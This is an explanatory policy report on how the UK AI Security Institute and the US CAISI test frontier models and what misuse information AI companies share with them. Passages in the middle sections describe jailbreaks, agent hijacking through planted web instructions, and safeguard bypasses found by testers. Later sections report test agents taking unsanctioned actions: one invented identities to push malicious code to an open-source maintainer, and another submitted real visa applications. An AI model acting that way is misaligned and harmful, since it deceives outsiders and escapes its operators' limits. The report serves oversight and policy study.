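# CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as Government Channels for Information on AI Misuse

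## What are the two institutes, and what can they require of AI companies?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release. They measure how much a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon. They also test its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account monitoring that a company uses to stop its model from helping with harmful acts. Because the institutes know the models and already deal with the companies, they are natural candidates to also receive information about how criminals and hostile states are using AI. They have no legal power to demand this information, and anything an AI company tells them is voluntary.

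### Origins, names and budgets

Both institutes go back to November 2023, when the UK government held the first major international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute that month, and the US government announced a US AI Safety Institute the week of the summit. According to the think tank CEPA, the British institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies, which helped it win the trust of the firms whose models it wanted to test.

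In February 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had over a hundred technical experts on its staff. In a December 2026 speech, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said AISI's funding was £80 million a year and compared this with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier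 AI testing* (2026).

The American institute has had three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls "recently renamed". The US government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The term implies nothing about how capable a given system is. Under every name, the centre has been part of the National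 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department.

CAISI has much less money than AISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, put its 2026 operating budget at about $15 million. This consists of $10 million that Congress appropriated for the fiscal year and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year in total, so the whole budget would pay for just over forty of them and leave nothing for computing. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the administration has assigned it would need $84 million. The larger figure is an advocate's estimate, though IFP based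 it on staff counts, which it compared with those of similar organisations, including AISI.

### What the law lets them demand

AISI has no power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and only new legislation could give it that power. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in November 2026. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or the disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI's judgement of a model differs from the company's. If AISI found a model alarming and the company wished to release it anyway, AISI could warn ministers and publish its findings, but could not block the release.

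CAISI has no stronger powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as establishing "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations under them. It lists no power to inspect, subpoena or penalise. Much of CAISI's other work comes from the AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House strategy that, as IFP notes, recommends actions to agencies but does not bind them. Congress has been slow to go further. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in October Senator Cantwell was still proposing a federal role in testing as one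 of her principles for future legislation.

Neither institute can require an AI company to hand over a model, an internal document or a report about a customer's misuse. A company can refuse a request, delay it or fulfill only part of it, and the institute can only ask again.

The leading companies have mostly agreed to testing. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), counted more than 30 advanced models tested. Companies benefit because government testers can draw on national-security knowledge that the companies lack. However, according to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, although developers had agreed to this at Bletchley Park. In September 2026, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own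 reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. The interruption resulted from the US government's request rather than a change in the companies' view of AISI, and AISI had no legal claim to access that it could use to oppose the request.

### The British argument over mandatory testing

British ministers have so far defended the voluntary arrangement while keeping open the option of a law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the answer.

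Narayan gave MPs a fuller defence on 8 July 2026, in the hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Narayan knew of no country outside the US that gets pre-release access to models through a statute. The UK gets access without one, and AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because, Narayan said, it had built a team worth cooperating with. Narayan argued that anyone who wants to replace this mechanism should first show that the new one would work as well, but was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point. In August, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had strayed outside their tests, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported the remark as a refusal to rule out mandatory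 testing.

Charlie Maynard, the Liberal Democrat MP who had asked the question, replied that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a shortened testing period had left it with only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, but conceded that the UK could not stop a model's release.

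Pressure for an AI law grew through the autumn. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation and an oversight body with enforcement powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the successor to the committee that had questioned Narayan, listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of mandatory incident reporting.

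On the first Saturday of December, Metreweli called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The next day the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing. Reynolds argued that the companies that matter are in the US and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology it needs for its own defence if it imposed such a rule alone. According to Business Quarter, the government's immediate aim is international agreement on safeguards, which it hopes to advance through its G20 presidency in 2027.

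The September episode weakens Narayan's case more than Reynolds's, because Narayan's depends on the voluntary system providing access, and for 17 days it did not. Reynolds can reply that a British statute would hardly have helped, because American companies would have faced a legal demand from London and a contrary request from Washington, and could have responded by keeping the product off the British market. Both sides can only guess how likely the companies would be to give up British customers.

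### Capability findings, vulnerability reports and misuse reports

Nearly all of this argument is about access to models, which gives a government only some of the information it might want about misuse. For example, a company might sell a hypothetical model called Heron through ordinary online accounts.

A *capability finding* is a test result showing what a model could help someone do. For example, testers put Heron in a simulated company network with one employee's password, and it takes control of the whole network in four out of ten attempts.

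A *vulnerability report* describes a flaw that lets someone defeat a model or its safeguards. For example, Heron normally refuses to write break-in software, but testers discover that it complies if they spread the request over several messages and present it as a classroom exercise. They send the company the exact wording so that it can fix the flaw.

A *misuse report*, also called threat intelligence, describes what real users did or tried to do with a model, who they appear to be and how they worked. For example, the company notices that three Heron accounts, all paid for with the same card, have been used for two weeks to write fake invoices addressed to hospital finance offices. It closes the accounts and records the dates, the targets, the methods and its best guess about who was behind them.

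A testing body routinely produces capability findings and vulnerability reports. It obtains the model, sets it tasks and scores the results, then attacks the safeguards and records which attacks succeed. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, gives some measure of both capability and safeguards. FedScoop reports that the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and that models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Beaumont describes AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, which found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. CEPA adds that AISI found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed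 before release.

Only the testers used the model in those tests, so even a perfect evaluation of Heron could not have revealed the hospital invoices. That evidence comes from the company's account monitoring. Automated filters flag a conversation, then staff read it and look for related accounts through payment details, connection records or working habits. The company has nothing to report until then, and by that point the model may have been on sale for months. The institutes see those records only if the company shares them. NIST's list of tasks for its centre covers capabilities, security vulnerabilities and foreign systems, but has no item on reports about a developer's own customers.

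Victims also hold evidence that AI companies may lack. A hospital that receives fraudulent invoices knows whether it paid them, which the AI company may not, but it may never learn that a model wrote them. IFP describes a planned American clearing house, the AI-ISAC, to which banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks. CAISI would help establish it and analyse the reports if it had the money, but the clearing house would be a separate body.

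In this debate, "incident" often refers to something other than misuse. eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs in July 2026. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and no human had asked for it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in its summary that recent incidents have damaged trust, and its examples are also of AI agents that broke out of test environments or got into government systems. A duty to report such incidents would not necessarily require a company to report the three Heron accounts. The committee treats the misuse of models separately, as something Parliament might make a crime.

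Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, so there may be no company able to report its misuse. In 2026, CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could do without the developer's permission. But when someone runs a downloaded copy privately, the developer has no account to monitor, and information about that person's crimes will have to come from victims and investigators.

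## What do AI companies tell the institutes, and does it include actual misuse?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its customers' accounts and choose to tell an institute what it finds. It works with each institute under a testing agreement, which gives the institute access to models and related information. The companies and institutes have publicly described these agreements as covering model access, joint research and fixing flaws, but none of the descriptions includes a commitment to report what customers have done with a model.

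### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release and do other research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but the announcement does not list the changes.

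NIST wrote that the agreements "support information-sharing", which it linked to voluntary product improvements and to the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. This wording is broad enough that a company could share a misuse report under it, since an account of a real attack would help CAISI understand what a model can do. But the announcement doesn't commit companies to share such reports. NIST also calls CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, but only for testing, research and best practices.

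Microsoft came closest to mentioning real crime. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that testing helps the company stay ahead of "AI-driven cyberattacks and other criminal misuses". Its work with CAISI includes looking for "misuse pathways", or ways someone could use a model to cause harm, and building shared datasets and methods for testing. Microsoft treats misuse here as a risk to test for. It promised to share what it learns from the partnerships, but did not promise to report cases that its own investigators find.

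There may be further terms that outsiders cannot read. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. The White House has not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

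### The British arrangements

Beaumont writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, each have a memorandum of understanding with the UK government that includes a commitment to work with AISI. Such a memorandum is usually a statement of intent that neither side could enforce in court.

Google DeepMind's research partnership with AISI, launched in late 2025, provides for "shared data access" and joint publications. Beaumont lists research questions as its topics, including whether people can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning, how AI systems affect their users socially and emotionally, and how AI affects economic activity. These topics suggest that the shared data may not include customer records.

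Microsoft's agreement with AISI covers methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also covers research on how conversational AI systems interact with people in sensitive contexts, which could involve studying real users. Microsoft presents the second part as research on society's resilience and does not mention passing on information about suspects.

### What changes hands during a test

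By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not yet released. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards for these tests. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of weapons if it refuses to discuss them, and a determined user might later find a way past the refusals. Testing these versions gives a better estimate of the worst case.

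Testing the safeguards themselves requires a protected version and knowledge of how the protection works. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed public list of what a company hands over. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguard systems that OpenAI had not made public
- "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails
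- OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitor models, the AI systems that watch for violations

OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing, including its system for banning accounts. This let AISI attack one component at a time without losing access whenever the monitoring detected an attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies also gave government researchers access to training data and to classifiers, the filters that sort harmful requests from harmless ones.

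The testers then send their findings to the company. AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI responded to AISI's vulnerability reports by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. One group of flaws would have let a user put harmful material into the product, or get it out, without triggering moderation.

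AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the project, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker who tried the same thing.

AISI therefore knows a good deal about the traces such an attacker would leave in OpenAI's records. But the list of what OpenAI provided does not include ordinary customers' records, so AISI could not have learned from those items whether anyone had actually left such traces.

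### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-documented finding is about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user, such as filling in forms on websites. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the version OpenAI released in July 2025.

Its testers found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought other protections in OpenAI's design would stop an attacker from exploiting either flaw. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The combined attack worked about half the time.

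CAISI used OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to help find security flaws in the agent itself. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

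In this case, after OpenAI gave it access, CAISI reported vulnerabilities that OpenAI could act on at once. The product was already in public use, so a criminal could in principle have found the same flaws first. OpenAI would have had to search its own records to find out whether one had, and it does not address this in its post.

On the same day in September 2025, Anthropic published its own account of working with the institutes. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic had given both governments access to its classifiers and to its Claude models at different stages of development. The testers found several ways to get past Claude's protections with hidden instructions. They also found a universal jailbreak that standard detection tools missed. Anthropic considered this flaw so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard system instead of just patching the flaw.

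NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI did this work in partnership with AISI. The findings the two companies described all came from government testers, and none concerned a crime by a customer.

### Whom the companies tell about real misuse

Both companies publish accounts of real misuse separately from their work with the institutes. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical indicators, digital traces that others can use to recognise an attack, with "relevant authorities".

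In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger case, in which a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic wrote that over ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with "authorities". OpenAI was just as general in its October 2025 threat report, writing that it bans accounts that break its rules and shares insights with "partners" where appropriate.

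"Authorities" could include CAISI or AISI, and a company might have told either of them privately. But these accounts name neither institute as a recipient, although both companies had named both institutes when describing their testing work in September 2025. Police and intelligence agencies seem more likely recipients because they can identify and pursue a suspect. The institutes receive a great deal of information about how people could misuse models, but no published agreement or case described here shows a company sending them a report of actual misuse.

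The companies' own channel for sharing information has a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading AI developers exchange safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, lists what this exchange covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
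- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking

A spy who tried to steal Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, would count as a threat. The three customers who used it to write fake hospital invoices probably would not, because they had bought access like anyone else. If they had used a jailbreak, the company could share the jailbreak's wording as a vulnerability without revealing anything about the customers or the hospitals. The categories can overlap, because technical indicators of an attack on a model may also help identify the attacker.

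The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, in which a company must formally notify an authority within a set time after an event. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it advised governments not to design information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting obligations by accident. A company would have a reason to share less if telling a competitor about a jailbreak could set a legal deadline for reporting it. The Forum also warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

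### Misuse as a kind of incident

At the 14 May 2026 workshop for which the Forum prepared its slides, two NIST staff members proposed a definition of "AI incident" that includes misuse. The AI Action Plan had directed NIST, including CAISI, to help bring AI into the standards and practices that incident response teams use. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classifies incidents by the role AI plays. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the use or failure of an AI system harms someone else.

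Misuse falls among the AI-induced incidents, along with malfunctions such as hallucinations. Raunak and Cihon gave three examples of misuse:

- someone uses a model to help create a biological weapon
- a state uses multiple accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations
- someone trains an uncensored model on the outputs of another model

The state with multiple accounts closely resembles the case Anthropic published six months earlier. A company following this scheme would treat such a case as an incident even though its model had worked normally and nobody had broken into its systems.

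However, the working definition covers only cases in which AI "caused harm", and the slides suggest that NIST might count only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. If the company behind Heron closed the three accounts before any hospital paid an invoice, there might be no incident under this definition, even though the company would still have a useful record of the methods, targets and suspects. Much threat intelligence concerns attempts that failed or that someone stopped early, so a strict requirement of harm would exclude a lot of it.

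NIST planned to update its advice on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI, and to write separate recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction. Those recommendations could cover how a company should investigate a case, contain it and preserve the evidence. They would not by themselves make anyone at CAISI responsible for receiving the results.

In November 2026, six months after the workshop, NIST published its report on the event, IR 8621, which drew on more than 400 participants. NIST's summary bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), includes misuse among the sources of harm that the report examines. It lists incident information sharing as an area for future work, along with evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

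### The October 2026 guidance

The US government moved faster on AI agents that misbehave on their own. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for this.

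The day after that appointment, CAISI published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the ninth is "Notify Government".

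According to Hoefer, the guidance sets up ways for developers to report incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. NIST is CAISI's parent agency, so CAISI's parent is a named recipient of both test results and reports of actual events. But the content of those reports depends on how an incident is defined.

The guidance concerns a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker slips hidden instructions to an agent, the resulting actions count as instructed, and NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more simply as actions "outside of the user's intent".

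Ordinary misuse therefore falls outside the definition. The Heron customers wanted fake invoices and Heron wrote them, so the model did what its users intended. An agent that breaks into a network at a spy's direction is also doing what its user intended. If the agent then attacked another network that the spy had not mentioned, that attack might qualify as a control incident, but the original break-in would not. The near-miss category, which covers events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, also excludes ordinary misuse.

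The guidance cites an older federal definition of a "cybersecurity incident", but only to contrast it with a control incident. The agencies explain that a control incident starts with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system or to information. The older definition includes violations of law and of "acceptable use policies". Read literally, this could cover a customer who breaks an AI company's terms of use, but the agencies do not ask AI companies to report customers on that basis.

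The task force may eventually ask for more. Hoefer says its interests are broader than the agencies' guidance and include breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that, at a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Those standards could cover accounts of attackers who use AI, depending on how the task force defines "cybersecurity information".

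The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The main law that supports such exchanges, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, expires in December 2026. It shields companies from wiretap and surveillance rules when they monitor their systems for defence, which lets them share threat intelligence with each other and with the government. Constantin writes that without it, company lawyers would be able to veto what their companies share.

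## Who else sees the information, and what stays secret?

Either institute may pass what it learns from a company to the other, or to other parts of its own government. Sharing between the two institutes is based on a memorandum of understanding that the UK and US governments signed on 1 April 2024.

### The 2024 memorandum

Both governments described the memorandum when they announced it, but neither announcement included the full text. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) "summarises key elements" of it. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) contains a minister's statement from two weeks later that lists the same activities.

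The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, test at least one publicly accessible model together and explore exchanging staff. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", which is broad enough to cover misuse reports as well as test results. But they would share it only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so the memorandum gives AISI no claim to anything that a law or a company's contract forbids CAISI to pass on.

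Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model used earlier, gives CAISI an unreleased successor. CAISI's testers find that a certain long preamble stops the model from refusing requests, and that it will then write working break-in software. They tell the company, but whether they may also tell AISI depends on the company's agreement with CAISI. If the agreement allows sharing with AISI, CAISI can send the exact wording, and AISI can try it on other models. If it requires the company's consent, the company might let CAISI describe the flaw in general terms but withhold the wording until the flaw is fixed. If it restricts results to the US government, CAISI can send AISI nothing, even if AISI is testing the same model that week.

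National law could also hinder cooperation between the two institutes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June. On its face, such an order would stop British testers from reproducing a flaw on the model, though CAISI might still be free to describe the flaw to them in writing.

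The answer could be different for a misuse report, such as one about the three Heron accounts that wrote fake hospital invoices. It would contain connection records, perhaps private messages, and the name of a cardholder whose card might have been stolen. Privacy law and the company's promises to its customers would matter as well as the testing agreement. British data protection law would require AISI to have a legal basis for holding the names and to keep no more than it needed. AISI doesn't investigate crimes, so it would struggle to justify keeping the cardholder's name. CAISI could remove the personal details and send only the dates, kinds of target and method. Researchers could learn from that version, but police could not use it to find the three customers.

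The two institutes have shared some test results. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's statement that AISI tested a near-final version of that model and gave its results to the US institute. This was in June 2024, two months before the US institute announced its own agreement with Anthropic, so the Americans learned about the model through the British. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said that the US institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback "in close collaboration" with AISI, which would have been difficult if the agreements had forbidden all sharing. CAISI has since renegotiated them, and the current terms may be different.

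### Three joint tests

The partnership's most visible products are three joint tests. The first covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes could routinely get around the version of the safeguards they tested. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of the American institute's attempts.

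The second covered OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 performed about as well as comparable models, except that it was better at cryptography. It solved 45% of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, while the best of the other models solved 35%. It solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models solved.

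In July 2026 the institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the best American models at hacking. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

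The institutes needed the developers' consent to test Claude and o1 because the models had not yet been released. They gave each company their findings before its model's release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the test as part of its work with outside experts. OpenAI mentioned the testing in its report on o1 but left out the results, which the institutes published about two weeks after the model's release.

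Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 to the public, and the institutes mention no agreement with the company. But they relied on American developers for the comparison, because they tested the American models with safeguards switched off, and the public cannot use the models in that form.

In both 2024 reports, the US institute published its biology results and AISI withheld its own. Evidently each institute decides for itself what to release, even from a joint exercise. None of the three reports used records of real customers' activity.

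### Onward sharing inside each government

In the US, other agencies take part in the testing. Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests on o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

A month before the o1 results came out, the US institute had set up a standing group for this kind of work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members:

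- the NSA and other parts of the Department of Defense
- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health

CAISI chairs the group, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

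In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) says one goal of the TRAINS taskforce is to "distribute findings to key partners" in the national-security community for use in their own missions. A company that lets CAISI test a model should therefore expect defence and intelligence agencies to see the results. Under the May 2026 agreements, NIST says, evaluators from across government may also join the tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS, and CAISI may test models in classified environments. If the results of such a test are classified too, CAISI would need permission to send them to AISI, even if the company had agreed to share them.

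NIST's March 2026 slide does not list the Justice Department or its FBI among the taskforce's members. One of the unnamed later participants may be a police or prosecuting body. But the taskforce's purpose is to test models, and NIST's publications about it describe no procedure for giving a suspect's details to investigators.

In the UK, AISI's best-documented partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence. AISI lists two pieces of joint work with the NCSC. One, from September 2025, looks at whether the methods for reporting software flaws could also work for AI safeguards. The other, from 2026, covers how defenders can use advanced AI. AISI also says it has worked with "government and experts" to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

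These are research and prevention projects. AISI has not announced a group like TRAINS, with named members and a stated aim of distributing findings. It may well share a great deal informally, especially now that it is part of the Cabinet Office, which also houses the government's national security secretariat. But outsiders know less about where AISI's findings go than about where CAISI's go.

### Who controls publication

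CAISI's testing agreements are not public. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details of those it announced in May 2026. According to a short summary in NIST's slides, CAISI gets access to models and a waiver of the company's terms of service so that its testers can attack the models. The agreements also provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and testing methods.

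The Commerce Department later removed its page about the May agreements from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The deletion did not necessarily mean that the testing had stopped. The UK government has published its general memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they do not set out the terms on which AISI tests models.

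In the US, the White House also appears to have a say in whether CAISI publishes its results. In a letter released in June 2026, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had been unable to publish assessments and why it had removed documents about its agreements.

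CAISI still publishes some assessments. Its assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, and NIST also lists assessments of two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Every assessment of an individual model on that list since the start of 2025 is of a Chinese model, although CAISI has also tested many American ones. This is partly because the AI Action Plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI also has no confidentiality agreements with their developers, as far as anyone outside knows. However, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

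AISI has published more about American models. Its posts include evaluations of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

AISI has also published findings that embarrassed it. After the July 2026 tests in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) named the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave the number of these actions each took. AISI also admitted its own mistakes, including badly configured tasks and a lack of live monitoring. It detected the problem on 28 July, and Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) covered the disclosure on 6 August.

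This is good evidence that AISI can publish awkward findings about companies whose cooperation it needs. It is weaker evidence about how AISI would handle misuse reports. AISI's own systems had recorded the July events, and some of the agents' activity was already visible on a public website. But a misuse report would be about a company's customers, and the company might supply it on condition that AISI keep it private.

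### What information law protects

Anyone can ask either government for documents, but both countries' freedom-of-information laws have exemptions that would cover much of what companies send. The US law exempts confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a business. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the business does not have to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Separate exemptions cover classified information and personal privacy.

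In Britain, section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act protects information that someone else gave the government in confidence. Section 43 covers harm to commercial interests and section 24 covers national security, but under both, the government must also weigh the public interest in release. Section 23 exempts anything that came from GCHQ, which includes the NCSC.

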